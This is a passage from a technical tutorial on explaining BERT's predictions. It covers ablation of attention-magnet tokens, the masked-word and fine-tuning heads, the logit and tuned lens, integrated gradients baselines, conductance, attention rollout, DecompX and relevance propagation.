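Erased words can't explain the whole drop to 6.8%. The control removed just as many tokens and left 74.0% of the labels correct, so the removals can't have covered nearly the whole text, and many words with intact vectors must have received wrong labels. Removing the early magnets damages the later computation for more than syntax. At layer 1, sentiment accuracy also fell, to 61.1%. If guessing gives 50%, the model lost almost three quarters of its advantage over chance.

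Special tokens could explain part of this. Liu and colleagues include them when measuring magnetism and don't report excluding them from the ablations. Many attention heads put surplus attention on [SEP], and both [SEP] and full stops retain information about position. Zeroing those vectors could disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to syntax.

The sentiment result at layer 12 gives a stronger reason for suspicion. A standard sentiment head takes only the final [CLS] vector, so zeroing any other token's output at layer 12 can't affect the prediction. If Liu and colleagues used such a head and zeroed that layer's output, the whole fall from 91.5% to 69.6% came from sentences in which [CLS] was zeroed. The head would give all those sentences the same label and be right about half the time. To produce the reported accuracy, [CLS] would have to be zeroed in roughly 53% of sentences. Random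 selection would seldom zero [CLS], which fits the control's score of 90.4%. This explanation depends on assumptions about the head and the exact point of the ablation, which anyone can check in the public code. They could also repeat the experiment without zeroing [CLS] and [SEP].

For question answering, Liu and colleagues compared tokens instead of removing them, since a model can't find an answer that has been removed. They fine-tuned BERT on SQuAD and tested whether answer tokens are more repelling than the rest. They used a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, where −1 means that every difference points the same way. Layers 1 to 8 showed no significant difference. The correlation was −0.60 at layer 9, about −0.94 at layers 10 and 11, and −0.999 at layer 12.

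This result agrees with the last phase that van Aken and colleagues described, and it covers a full validation set instead of a few plots. We would also expect it from the answer-span head, because training rewards BERT for making the answer's final vectors different from the others.

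## How the prediction head turns hidden states into answers

The answer-span head is one of several heads that can be added to BERT. Each uses the final hidden states differently, so the same hidden states can lead to a right answer through one head and a wrong answer through another. An explanation of a prediction therefore has to cover the head as well as the layers below it.

### The masked-word head, one operation at a time

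The masked-word head first passes the [MASK] vector through a dense layer (a 768 × 768 matrix with a bias, $b_{FC}$), which converts it into new coordinates. Final hidden states therefore don't have to use the same coordinates as the word table. Comparing a layer-12 vector directly with the table, as Conti and colleagues did for "ashamed", skips this conversion, which BERT applies when it makes predictions.

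The head then applies a GELU and layer normalisation. The normalisation removes the vector's overall scale, then multiplies by a learned gain $g$ and adds a learned bias $b_{LN}$. Doubling every component of the GELU's output would therefore leave the prediction unchanged.

Finally, the head takes the dot product of the result with each word's vector $E_w$ in the word table and adds an output bias, one number per vocabulary entry. With $n$ as the normalised vector before the gain and bias, the logit of word $w$ is

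$$\ell_w = (g \odot n)\cdot E_w + b_{LN}\cdot E_w + b_{\text{last},w}$$

Only the first part depends on the sentence. The softmax responds only to differences between logits, so it is clearest to compare two candidates:

$$\log\frac{p_a}{p_b} = (g \odot n)\cdot(E_a - E_b) + b_{LN}\cdot(E_a - E_b) + b_{\text{last},a} - b_{\text{last},b}$$

In an invented example, the logit for "hairy" minus the logit for "brown" is the sum of 2.0 from the sentence, −1.2 from the normalisation bias and −0.1 from the output biases. The total is 0.7, which makes "hairy" about twice as likely as "brown". Without the normalisation bias, the total would be 1.9 and "hairy" would be almost seven times as likely.

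This accounting is exact, but it extends back only to the GELU. The GELU can't be applied to the four terms of a hidden state separately, so any figure for attention's share of a word's logit depends on how we choose to divide the GELU's output among them.

### Where word frequency enters

The middle part of the formula, $b_{LN}\cdot E_w$, gives every word a fixed bonus or penalty. Kobayashi and colleagues found that it closely follows word frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.84 in BERT-base and 0.74 in BERT-large. As the table shows, removing this bias also moves the model's average prediction much further from corpus word frequencies than removing either of the head's other two biases.

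| Model | Nothing removed | Without $b_{LN}$ | Without $b_{FC}$ | Without $b_{\text{last}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| BERT-large | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

BERT's training put most of the adjustment for word frequency into 768 numbers that all words share, although the output bias has a separate number for every word and could have stored the frequencies directly. People who build classifiers often set such a bias to the class frequencies before training starts.

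Masked words come from ordinary text, so the average prediction of any well-trained model has to resemble overall word frequencies. Damage almost anywhere in the model could disturb that match. But removing the other two biases has only a small effect, so general damage is a poor explanation here.

The average cosine of 0.08 between this bias and the vectors just before it doesn't show whether frequency enters only at this point. Those vectors have already passed through the head's dense layer, GELU and division by the standard deviation, so the measurement doesn't describe the layer-12 hidden states.

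Cosine also ignores length. If the vector is ten times as long as the bias, a cosine of 0.08 means that its component along the frequency direction is 0.8 times the length of the bias, which is hardly negligible. That component could favour common words in one sentence and rare words in another, as a good prediction should. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that the head adds the same preference for common words in every sentence. The layers may well produce the frequency expectations that depend on the sentence.

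The same direction also affects comparisons between word vectors. When Kobayashi and colleagues removed it from every word vector in BERT-base, the average cosine similarity between them fell from 0.15 to 0.09, so some of the apparent similarity between words reflects only shared frequency.

### One word table for input and output

Anyone who edits the word table should first give the head its own copy, so that the edit affects only the input embeddings or only the head. Rerunning the model after copying but before editing should give the same output as the original model. If it doesn't, the copying went wrong. Some software links the two tables again when it saves or reloads a model, so the check is worth repeating.

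The gradient of a prediction with respect to the shared embedding table also adds the table's effect through the input to its effect through the output. The gradient with respect to the layer-0 vectors includes only the effect through the input.

The head mostly can't recognise an input word from its own embedding, even though the head and the input embeddings share a table. Its accuracy on the input term is only 3.08%. One likely reason is that the head's dense layer was trained on complete layer-12 vectors. Mickus and colleagues credit a reviewer with pointing out the shared table and leave its implications for later work.

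### Reading a prediction at intermediate layers

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies a model's prediction head to its intermediate layers and lists the top words at each layer. In BERT, this means passing the [MASK] vector from layer 3, for example, through the dense layer, GELU, normalisation and word table as though it came from layer 12.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, points out that the logit lens assumes an intermediate hidden state already has the format that the output layer needs. There is little reason to assume this of BERT, which rescales the hidden state after every block, with different gains each time, and adds new offsets. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) notes that the logit lens mainly suits models that normalise before each block. It can mislead even in those models. In BLOOM and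 OPT-125M, the top word was often just the input token in more than half of the layers.

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, measured the problem in BERT-large, which has 24 layers. They took sentences from Wikipedia, masked one random token in each, and ran the pretrained head on the [MASK] vector at every layer. They checked whether the top word at each layer was among the top 1, 5 or 10 words of BERT's final prediction. For the first ten layers, agreement was close to zero at all three cutoffs.

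To correct this, they learned a linear map from each layer to the last. With $z_s^l$ as the [MASK] vector of sentence $s$ at layer $l$, the map is the matrix that minimises the squared error over 9,000 sentences:

$$A_l = \arg\min_A \sum_s \lVert A\, z_s^l - z_s^{24} \rVert^2$$

The head then runs on $A_l z^l$ instead of $z^l$. The map takes one token's vector at a time, so it can't add information from the rest of the sentence. In the first ten layers, agreement rose to between 8% and 52%, depending on the layer and on how many top words counted. The table shows the leading candidates for "aldridge had shoulder surgery in [MASK]."

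| Layer | Raw reading | With the linear map |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | fellowship, employment, agreement | time, it, her |
| 12 | cyclist, emergencies, seniors | 2009, 2008, 2010 |
| 24 | september, november, december | (the same) |

The mapped list shows that a date is already predictable halfway through BERT, though the final answer is a month, not a year. The raw list alone would suggest that BERT connects the gap with cycling at that point.

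In a manual check of 50 news sentences, the candidates fitted the grammar in 85.4% of cases with the map and 52.8% without it. Fitting the grammar is much easier than matching BERT's answer, as the dates show. The maps seem robust. Maps fitted on news also worked on Wikipedia and vice versa, with an average change of about one percentage point or less, and BERT-base showed the same general trends.

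Yom Din and colleagues say that BERT often predicts its final output in early layers, because the mapped readings match that output in more than a quarter of cases from layer 3 onwards, but the experiment doesn't quite establish this. A map fitted to the final vectors is a kind of probe that can use any regularity linking early vectors to later ones, including some that BERT has yet to use. Random positions in text also include many commas and words like "of", which can be guessed from a rough idea of the grammar.

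As with other probes, layer 0 is a useful baseline, because the map reaches any agreement there without information from the sentence. Splitting the results into content words and function words would also help.

Even an accurate reading of a hidden state can be a poor guide to how the model reaches its answer. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on later may never appear among the top words.

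For BERT-base, it is reasonable to fit one map per layer on [MASK] vectors from several thousand sentences, then report how often each layer's prediction agrees with the final one on new sentences. If layer 4 agrees 30% of the time, readers should know that before they see its word list. An easy way to check the code is to confirm that the raw reading at layer 12 exactly matches the model's output. The tuned lens instead trains its map to match the final word probabilities rather than the final vectors, so directions that hardly affect the prediction have little influence on the fit.

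### Using the head to decode saliency

A sentiment classifier has no masked-word head, but a researcher can use the one from pretraining to interpret the classifier's hidden states. *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers* (Hou and Castanon, 2023) does this with RoBERTa-base, a model with BERT's architecture that Facebook trained for longer and on more text than BERT.

Suppose the gradients show that the vector at position 5 of layer 7 matters for the predicted label. By layer 7, that vector contains information from many tokens, so the importance doesn't belong only to the word at position 5. Hou and Castanon divide the importance among the tokens in three steps.

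1. For each position $i$ in the chosen layer, multiply each component of the hidden state by the gradient of the predicted label's score $y$, and add up the products: $a_i = \sum_k \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_{i,k}}\, h_{i,k}$.
2. Run the pretrained masked-word head on each hidden state to get $P_{i,u}$, the probability of word $u$ at position $i$.
3. Keep only the words that occur in the text and give each one the score $s_u = \max\left(0, \sum_i P_{i,u}\, a_i\right)$.

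Suppose a made-up text contains the words "dull" and "plot", and its two positions have importance 2 and 1. The head assigns "dull" a probability of 0.7 at the first position and 0.3 at the second, so "dull" scores 2 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.3 = 1.7. "Plot" has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, so it scores 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.6.

To evaluate the scores, Hou and Castanon revealed the words of a masked text in order of importance and tracked the classifier's accuracy. A good ranking makes accuracy rise early, so the area under the curve is large. They also hid words from the full text, where a smaller area counts as better. (The paper describes hiding the least important words first, but a quick fall in accuracy is a success only if the most important ones go first.)

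| Method | Film reviews, revealing | Film reviews, hiding | News topics, revealing | News topics, hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded saliency, best layer | 0.867 | 0.609 | 0.895 | 0.739 |
| Same gradient scores at layer 0, not decoded | 0.797 | 0.713 | 0.853 | 0.804 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.804 | 0.756 | 0.897 | 0.661 |
| Shapley values | | | 0.905 | 0.567 |
| Random order | 0.748 | 0.770 | 0.829 | 0.841 |

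The lead on film reviews is weaker evidence than it appears, because the integrated gradients came from a different, larger model, RoBERTa-large. On news topics, integrated gradients and Shapley values (which average a word's effect over many combinations of other words) do better on both tests. Hou and Castanon chose the best layers, 7 for reviews and 6 for news, using the results of these same tests.

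The table also doesn't isolate the effect of decoding, because the layer-0 scores and the decoded scores come from different layers. Isolating it would require comparing the decoded scores with layer-7 scores that assign each position's importance to its own word.

Hou and Castanon's method relies on the conjecture that the masked-word head is a "universal decoder" for every layer. Yom Din and colleagues' raw readings are evidence against this for BERT, but not decisive evidence, because they cover masked positions and most positions here contain visible words. The method also inherently loses information. If the head decodes the vector for "awful" as "terrible", and "terrible" isn't in the text, that probability is left out of the scores. And because the head outputs words and not positions, two occurrences of "not" get the same score even if only one of them matters. The method needs only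 one backward pass and no labels, so it may still be useful for a first look.

### The heads that fine-tuning adds

Devlin and colleagues emphasise that adapting BERT to a task takes just one additional output layer. How easy the adapted model is to explain depends on which final vectors that layer uses and whether it contains a nonlinear step.

| Head | Final vectors used | Nonlinear steps before the logits | Softmax over |
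|---|---|---|---|
| Masked word | [MASK] | GELU, layer normalisation | vocabulary |
| Pooler and classifier | [CLS] | tanh | labels |
| Token label | each token separately | none | labels, for each token |
| Answer span | all tokens | none | tokens in the input |

With $z_t$ as the layer-12 vector of token $t$, the logits of the pooler with its classifier, and of the token-label head, are

$$\tanh(z_{\text{CLS}} W_p + b_p)\,W_c + b_c \qquad \text{and} \qquad z_t A + c$$

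The token-label head is linear, so the four-term split passes through it exactly. The logit for "person" is the sum of four dot products, one each for the input, attention, feed-forward and bias terms, plus the label's offset in $c$. The split is not exact through the pooler, because tanh flattens large values. At an input of 3 its slope is only about 0.01, so a gradient can make a component look irrelevant even though setting it to zero would change the label.

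The pooler usually starts with weights from the next-sentence task, unlike the classifier after it. Software that reinitializes or skips the pooler changes the starting point for fine-tuning, so a write-up should state whether the pooler was pretrained, reinitialized or omitted.

For the start of an answer, the span head uses one learned vector $S$:

$$P(\text{start} = t) = \frac{\exp(S \cdot z_t)}{\sum_u \exp(S \cdot z_u)}$$

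A token's probability of starting the answer depends on the scores of all the other tokens. "Cats" can become the answer because its own score rose or because the score of "mice" fell, so an explanation has to look at the runner-up too. A vector added to every token's final hidden state cancels out because it changes all start scores by the same amount. The bias of BERT's last layer normalisation is one example. In a token-label head, the same bias can shift every token towards one label.

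### What fine-tuning changes in the encoder

Fine-tuning changes BERT's last layers the most. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Learning Dynamics of BERT Fine-Tuning*, compared BERT-large before and after training on sentiment, paraphrase and sentence-inference tasks. The attention weights hardly changed in the lower and middle layers but changed drastically in the last ones. The layers' outputs also changed more with depth, partly because each layer's input already includes the changes made below it.

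To find out which layers matter for the final output, researchers reset one layer of the fine-tuned model to its pretrained parameters and measured how much the last layer's output changed. Resetting any one of the first 11 layers had little effect, though resetting middle or late layers had more than resetting early ones.

This doesn't show that the changes in the first 11 layers are useless. Hao and colleagues reset one layer at a time, and small effects could add up if all 11 went back together. They also measured the output with SVCCA, which finds pairs of directions that correlate between two sets of vectors and subtracts the average correlation $\rho_i$ from 1:

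$$D = 1 - \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\rho_i$$

Rotations and rescalings don't change this kind of correlation, so the distance can stay near zero while the vectors move to coordinates that the existing classifier can't use. Task accuracy after each reset would be more informative.

Hao and colleagues also trained models with different random seeds. On the two larger datasets, attention in the lower and middle layers was similar across seeds, but attention in the last layers differed. A description of a last-layer attention pattern may therefore fit one fine-tuned BERT but not another trained on the same data.

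Mickus and colleagues used the four-term split to compare pretrained BERT-base with one version fine-tuned to tag names and another fine-tuned to answer questions. In both fine-tuned versions, the input and bias terms made up a much smaller share of the hidden states than in the pretrained model. The attention term's shares correlated least with those in the pretrained model, so attention seems to have changed most. The name-tagging model changed mostly from layer 8 upwards, but the question-answering model also had a large change in its attention term at layer 1.

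The layer-1 change is an exception to the idea that fine-tuning leaves the early layers unchanged. Mickus and colleagues take it to mean that question answering requires more drastic adaptation. That's plausible, since the model has to relate a question to a passage, which name tagging doesn't require. But they measured both models on sentences from the European Parliament, with no questions, so the input was unlike what the question-answering model saw in fine-tuning. They also tested only one model per task. Hao and colleagues didn't test question answering, so their results neither support nor contradict the finding.

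Freezing layers during fine-tuning is a different test from resetting them afterwards, because the other layers can adjust to the frozen parameters. Good accuracy therefore shows that the task doesn't require changes in the frozen layers, even if an unrestricted model would have made some. When Devlin and colleagues froze the whole encoder, their name recogniser did almost as well as with full fine-tuning, so the changes fine-tuning makes from layer 8 upwards can't be essential for recognising names, at least when a recurrent network on top does some of the processing.

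Further training on new text can also change a word-prediction head. When Kobayashi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on abstracts of machine-learning papers, the correlation between the words' fixed bonuses and their frequency in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62. If a BERT trained further on medical notes starts to prefer medical words, a similar shift in its head may be part of the reason, but these experiments did not show this for BERT.

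### When the head accounts for the result

If two systems have identical hidden states but give different answers, the difference comes from the head. The feed-forward term is an extreme case, since BERT's own head recovers almost no masked words from it, while a newly trained head recovers more than half. The head also accounts for the improvement when a system with a frozen BERT becomes more accurate after its linear classifier is replaced with a two-layer network or its head is trained on more labels.

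Attributing a result to the encoder requires the opposite comparison, in which the encoder varies and the same kind of head is trained from scratch on the same data each time. Mickus and colleagues made this comparison by repeating their test on names in social media posts with a BERT already fine-tuned to tag names in news articles. The scores are F1, averaged over entity types and five runs.

| Terms given to the classifier | Pretrained encoder | Encoder fine-tuned on news |
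|---|---|---|
| Input | 13.25 | 12.83 |
| Attention | 32.91 | 39.28 |
| Feed-forward | 30.76 | 38.68 |
| Bias | 5.07 | 9.98 |
| All four | 32.30 | 38.52 |

The gain of about six points with all four terms comes from the encoder, because the classifiers had the same form and training data in both columns. Fine-tuning evidently made names easier to extract from what the attention and feed-forward blocks add. The input term didn't improve, though its scores varied by more than four points between runs.

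A head trained on one fine-tuned BERT may fail on another because the two models use different coordinates for the same information. The failure would look like missing information even though only the coordinates differ, so swapping trained heads between models is not a substitute for retraining them.

A classifier's offsets can also produce an answer with little influence from the text. If 90% of the training messages are harmless, an offset of $\log(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.2, in favour of "harmless" gives that label a 90% probability before the text has any effect. Running the head on the average of the final [CLS] vectors from many varied messages shows the model's default answer. When a message gets nearly the same scores as this average, token attributions have little to explain.

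## Tracing one prediction back to tokens and layers

When a message's scores differ clearly from the model's default answer, something in the text caused the difference, and attribution methods divide it among the tokens. Some, such as integrated gradients, vary the input and measure how the output changes. Others trace each token's contribution through a single run of the model. Their results often disagree, so it matters what each score measures and how to test it.

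### Integrated gradients

A gradient describes the output's response at one point, which is a problem when the function has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 2, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the input would get no credit. Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline input $x'$, moving in a straight line to the real input $x$, and adding up the gradients along the way:

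$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the score being explained and $i$ is one number in the input. The attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

Take $f = x_1 x_2$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (2, 3). A fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the path, the inputs are $2\alpha$ and $3\alpha$. The gradient for $x_1$ is the current value of $x_2$, and vice versa, so

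$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 2\int_0^1 3\alpha\, d\alpha = 3, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 3\int_0^1 2\alpha\, d\alpha = 3$$

Each input receives 3, and the total is 6, which equals $f(2,3) - f(0,0)$. Multiplying each input by its gradient at the end point would give 6 for each, and the total of 12 would be twice the actual change in $f$.

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over $m$ steps. If we take the gradient at the end of each step, 10 steps give each input 3.3 and 50 steps give 3.06. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the true difference, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They recommend comparing the total with the true difference every time and adding steps if they don't match.

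Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided between the inputs. If the path starts at (1, 0) instead, the baseline output is still 0 and the attributions still sum to 6, but $x_1$ receives 1.5 and $x_2$ receives 4.5.

### Choosing a baseline for BERT

There is no path from one token to another, since nothing lies halfway between "dull" and "great" in the vocabulary. The path therefore has to run through the embedding vectors. For a fine-tuned classifier, the procedure is:

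1. Choose the score to explain. The predicted label's logit minus the runner-up's is a good choice.
2. Choose a baseline vector for each token, and keep the real vectors for [CLS] and [SEP].
3. Run the model at each step between the baseline and the real vectors, and record the gradients.
4. Average the gradients, multiply by the difference between the real vector and the baseline, and add up the 768 products for each token.
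5. Check that the token scores add up to the change in the output.

The result is one signed number per token. Adding the scores of a word's pieces gives a score for the whole word and leaves the total unchanged. Some studies take the length of the vector of 768 products instead of their sum, which removes the sign and breaks completeness.

The baseline represents the absence of a word, and people disagree about which vector does that best. The choice affects the attributions even in a linear classifier. Suppose the score for "negative review" is the sum of one contribution per token, with 2.0 from "dull" and 0.5 from "plot" (invented numbers). Integrated gradients then assigns each token its own contribution minus the baseline vector's contribution.

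| Baseline | Contribution of the baseline vector | "dull" | "plot" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| [MASK] | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| [PAD] | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

With [PAD], "plot" has the largest score and counts against the prediction. All three rows are correct accounts of different comparisons.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero vector for text, on the grounds that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. That argument fits BERT poorly because of layer normalisation. If the word, position and segment vectors all start from zero, every point on the path is a scaled-down copy of the same sum $v$, and

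$$\mathrm{LN}(\alpha v) = \mathrm{LN}(v) \quad \text{for any } \alpha > 0$$

apart from the tiny constant inside the square root. The output jumps just above zero and then stays flat, so a few hundred evenly spaced steps miss the whole change. The scores add up to almost nothing, and step 5 reveals the error. Zeroing only the word vectors avoids the jump but enlarges the position vectors after normalisation.

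The other common baseline is [PAD], the token that fills up short texts in a batch. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) objects that the [PAD] vector is untrained and so could happen to lie close to some words and far from others. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) also prefers [MASK] but suggests the opposite reason, that training may have changed the [PAD] vector. In BERT that vector can't be entirely untrained, because the masked-word head uses the same embedding table and training lowers the score of every wrong answer, including [PAD].

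The second paper reports the model's output at each baseline, which should be near zero. For texts of 25 to 100 tokens, it was 0.05 to 0.08 with [MASK] and 0.69 to 1.12 with [PAD]. For a text of one token, both gave about 1.4, so [MASK] does not guarantee a neutral starting point. In a two-label classifier, the output that should be near zero is the difference between the logits, because a classifier with no preference gives each label a probability of 0.5.

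*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defends [MASK] as the baseline for a model trained with masks, because training replaced tokens with [MASK] many times. This applies only partly to BERT, since pretraining replaced about 12% of tokens with [MASK], never a whole text, and fine-tuning normally uses none. Whichever baseline is used, BERT wasn't trained on the intermediate points between the baseline and the input.

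No baseline for integrated gradients is safe enough to use without comparing it with others. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four for RoBERTa: zero, [MASK], [PAD] and the average of all input embeddings. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) treats integrated gradients as eight methods, one for each combination of zero or mask baseline, 100 or 1,000 steps, and probability or logit. If the top words differ between the [MASK] and average-embedding baselines, an explanation should report both sets of words.

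### Separate scores for word, position and segment

The same calculation can treat a token's word, position and segment vectors as three inputs, each of which needs its own baseline. For positions, Captum's tutorial uses position 0 for every token. All three inputs move from their baselines together, and the three sets of scores add up to the total change.

A text in which every token is at position 0 never occurs in training. A token's position score therefore measures the effect of moving it from that artificial arrangement to its real position, and [CLS] always scores zero because its real position is 0. A comment in the code mentions shuffled positions as an alternative. Averaging over several shuffles would compare the real order with other orders, which is closer to what people usually want to know.

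The tutorial also contains an accidental demonstration of how much baselines matter. When only the words changed, "what" and "important" scored highest for the start of the answer. When positions and segments also started from baselines, the highest word scores went to "it" (0.41) and a comma (0.40), and "what" dropped out of the top five. The model, the sentence and the prediction were the same. (The second path also ran through the vectors before normalisation rather than after it, so the position baseline may not account for the whole change.)

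### Conductance: scores inside the model

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended integrated gradients to hidden units. As the input moves from the baseline to its real value, a hidden unit $y$ changes too, and its conductance is the part of the output change that passes through it:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^y(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

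The second form comes from Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, who call it neuron integrated gradients. It removes the sum over inputs and leads to a simple calculation. At each step, multiply the gradient for the unit by the change in its activation since the previous step, then add up the products:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^y(x) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F(x^{(k)})}{\partial y}\left(y(x^{(k)}) - y(x^{(k-1)})\right)$$

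Conductance changes the whole input, and the activation changes as a result, whereas the search for knowledge neurons kept the prompt fixed and scaled one activation up from zero.

Conductance is complete within each layer, meaning that the scores for all 768 units of every token add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. Every layer therefore has the same total, so the total doesn't measure a layer's importance. Layers can differ only in how that total is spread over tokens and units. One could compute conductance for the output of an attention block alone, leaving out the residual path, and the totals would then differ between layers. But the residual path's share would include everything that earlier blocks had added.

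The pattern also depends partly on the prediction head. With a sentiment head, all of the conductance at layer 12 is at [CLS], however important the other words were.

We can use this to find a flaw in Captum's example. Its heat map for the start of the answer gives "what" increasing scores up to layer 9 and "em" remarkably high scores in the last three layers. But the predicted start is "to", and its start score depends only on its own vector at layer 12. "Em" can get credit at that layer only because the code explains the highest start score at each step, and at some steps that must have been the score of "em". Explaining the score of one fixed token would prevent this. The code also passes finished layer-0 vectors to Hugging Face's model as if they were word vectors, so the model adds position and segment vectors a second time and normalises again. Anyone adapting the code should first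 check that passing in vectors this way gives the same scores as passing in the original tokens.

Two studies tested how well conductance and related scores predict the effect of removing units, though neither used a transformer. On an image classifier, Dhamdhere and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between a unit's conductance and the fall in the model's score after the unit was removed. The correlation was 0.07 for activation alone and 0.92 for the gradient multiplied by the activation. They argue that the test favours this last measure because removing one unit at a time resembles taking a gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues compared neuron integrated gradients with DeepLIFT, which replaces gradients with differences from a reference input. They removed groups of units from a digit classifier and compared the actual change in the output with the sum of the units' scores. At the second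 layer, the average error was 256 for neuron integrated gradients and 146 for DeepLIFT, which also ran about 37 times faster than the 10-step version of neuron integrated gradients. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) applies neuron integrated gradients to a search reranker.

### Carrying token contributions forward

A different family of methods starts from the measures of context mixing within a single layer and combines them across all twelve. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, is the simplest. It averages the attention weights over the heads to get a table $A_l$ for each layer, mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the tables together:

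$$R = \tilde A_{12}\,\tilde A_{11}\cdots \tilde A_1, \qquad \tilde A_l = \tfrac12 A_l + \tfrac12 I$$

Suppose token A gives 0.4 of its attention to itself and 0.6 to token B, while B attends only to itself. Averaging the attention matrix with the identity matrix changes A's row to 0.7 and 0.3. After two such layers, A contributes 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of its own vector and B contributes 0.51.

Rollout has the same faults as the raw attention weights it uses, and it overstates how much tokens mix by giving attention and the residual connection equal shares. GlobEnc, by Modarressi and colleagues, replaces the weights with vector lengths that account for both residual connections and both normalisations, but it leaves out what the feed-forward block adds. ALTI, by Ferrando and colleagues, uses the distance between each contribution and the attention block's output instead of a length.

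All three reduce each contribution to a single number before passing it to the next layer, which discards the contribution's direction. If layer 3 adds a vector from "not" to [CLS] and layer 8 adds another from "not" that cancels it, rollout adds two positive shares even though the vectors sum to zero.

*DecompX* avoids this by keeping the vectors. It writes every hidden state as a sum of one vector per input token, $x_t = \sum_k x_{t \leftarrow k}$, and sends these vectors through the next layer. Attention averages them with the attention weights from the original forward pass, and the normalisation divides them by the standard deviation from that pass. Two parts of the model need a special rule.

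The first is the GELU, which DecompX replaces with a straight line through the origin and the point given by the unit's actual input and output. This gives the same rule that Kobayashi and colleagues derived from integrated gradients for a single feed-forward block, and the parts still add up to the real output. DecompX treats the tanh in the pooler the same way.

The second rule is for biases, which belong to no token. DecompX divides each bias $b$ among the tokens according to how strongly each token's vector $z_k$ lines up with it, ignoring the sign:

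$$\omega_k = \frac{\lvert b \cdot z_k \rvert}{\sum_r \lvert b \cdot z_r \rvert}$$

If the bias is (1, 0) and the token vectors are (3, 0) and (−1, 2), their dot products with the bias are 3 and −1. Splitting the bias in proportion to the absolute values of these products gives three quarters to the first token and one quarter to the second.

Finally, the parts of the [CLS] vector pass through the pooler and classifier, giving each token a positive or negative score for every label. A label's token scores add up to its logit because the decomposition includes the biases. *DecompX* reports that leaving the biases out would make special tokens such as [SEP] look disproportionately important.

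Dividing the biases is a convention that can mislead. If a classifier's offset favours "harmless" by 2.2, DecompX shares that 2.2 among the words, so a neutral word may seem to support the label. Integrated gradients avoids this problem because the offset is the same for the input and the baseline, so it cancels out.

The comparison below uses fine-tuned BERT-base models. The test masks the tokens each method ranks highest and measures how much the predicted label's probability drops, averaged over several masking levels. A larger drop counts as better.

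| Method | Film reviews (SST-2) | Sentence inference (MNLI) | Question and answer (QNLI) | Hate speech (HateXplain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with feed-forward blocks | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Gradient × input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
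| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

DecompX has the best score in every column by a wide margin. When the test kept only the 10% of tokens each method ranked highest in film reviews, accuracy fell from 92.89% by 2.64 points with DecompX, 7.34 points with the next-best vector method and 15.6 points with the best gradient method.

Some of DecompX's lead probably comes from how the other methods were set up. Integrated gradients used a step size of 0.1, or about ten steps, and scored each token by the length of its vector, so it couldn't distinguish words that supported the label from words that opposed it. GlobEnc and ALTI have the same limitation. Masking an opposing word raises the label's probability, which lowers the method's score on this test. *DecompX* found that leaving out the classification head did more damage than leaving out the feed-forward blocks or the biases, but the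 version without the head also used vector lengths and so lost the signs. A fairer comparison would use signed integrated gradients with a [MASK] baseline and at least 100 steps.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works in the other direction. It starts with the predicted score and divides it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the tokens. A common rule gives input $a_i$ of a linear layer with weights $w_{ij}$ the relevance

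$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_r a_r w_{rj} + \epsilon}\, R_j$$

If a unit has relevance 8 and received 3 from one input and 1 from another, the inputs get relevances of 6 and 2. If it received 3 and −2, they get 24 and −16, and these values can grow without limit as the sum of the contributions nears zero. The small $\epsilon$, which has the same sign as the sum, limits this growth.

LRP needs extra rules for a transformer because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and normalisation divides by a standard deviation that also depends on it. One adaptation treats the attention weights and standard deviations as constants and passes relevance through the GELU unchanged. This makes the remaining computation linear for that one input sentence, so LRP, which divides the score backwards, gives the same token scores as DecompX, which carries the contributions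 forward, except for the biases.

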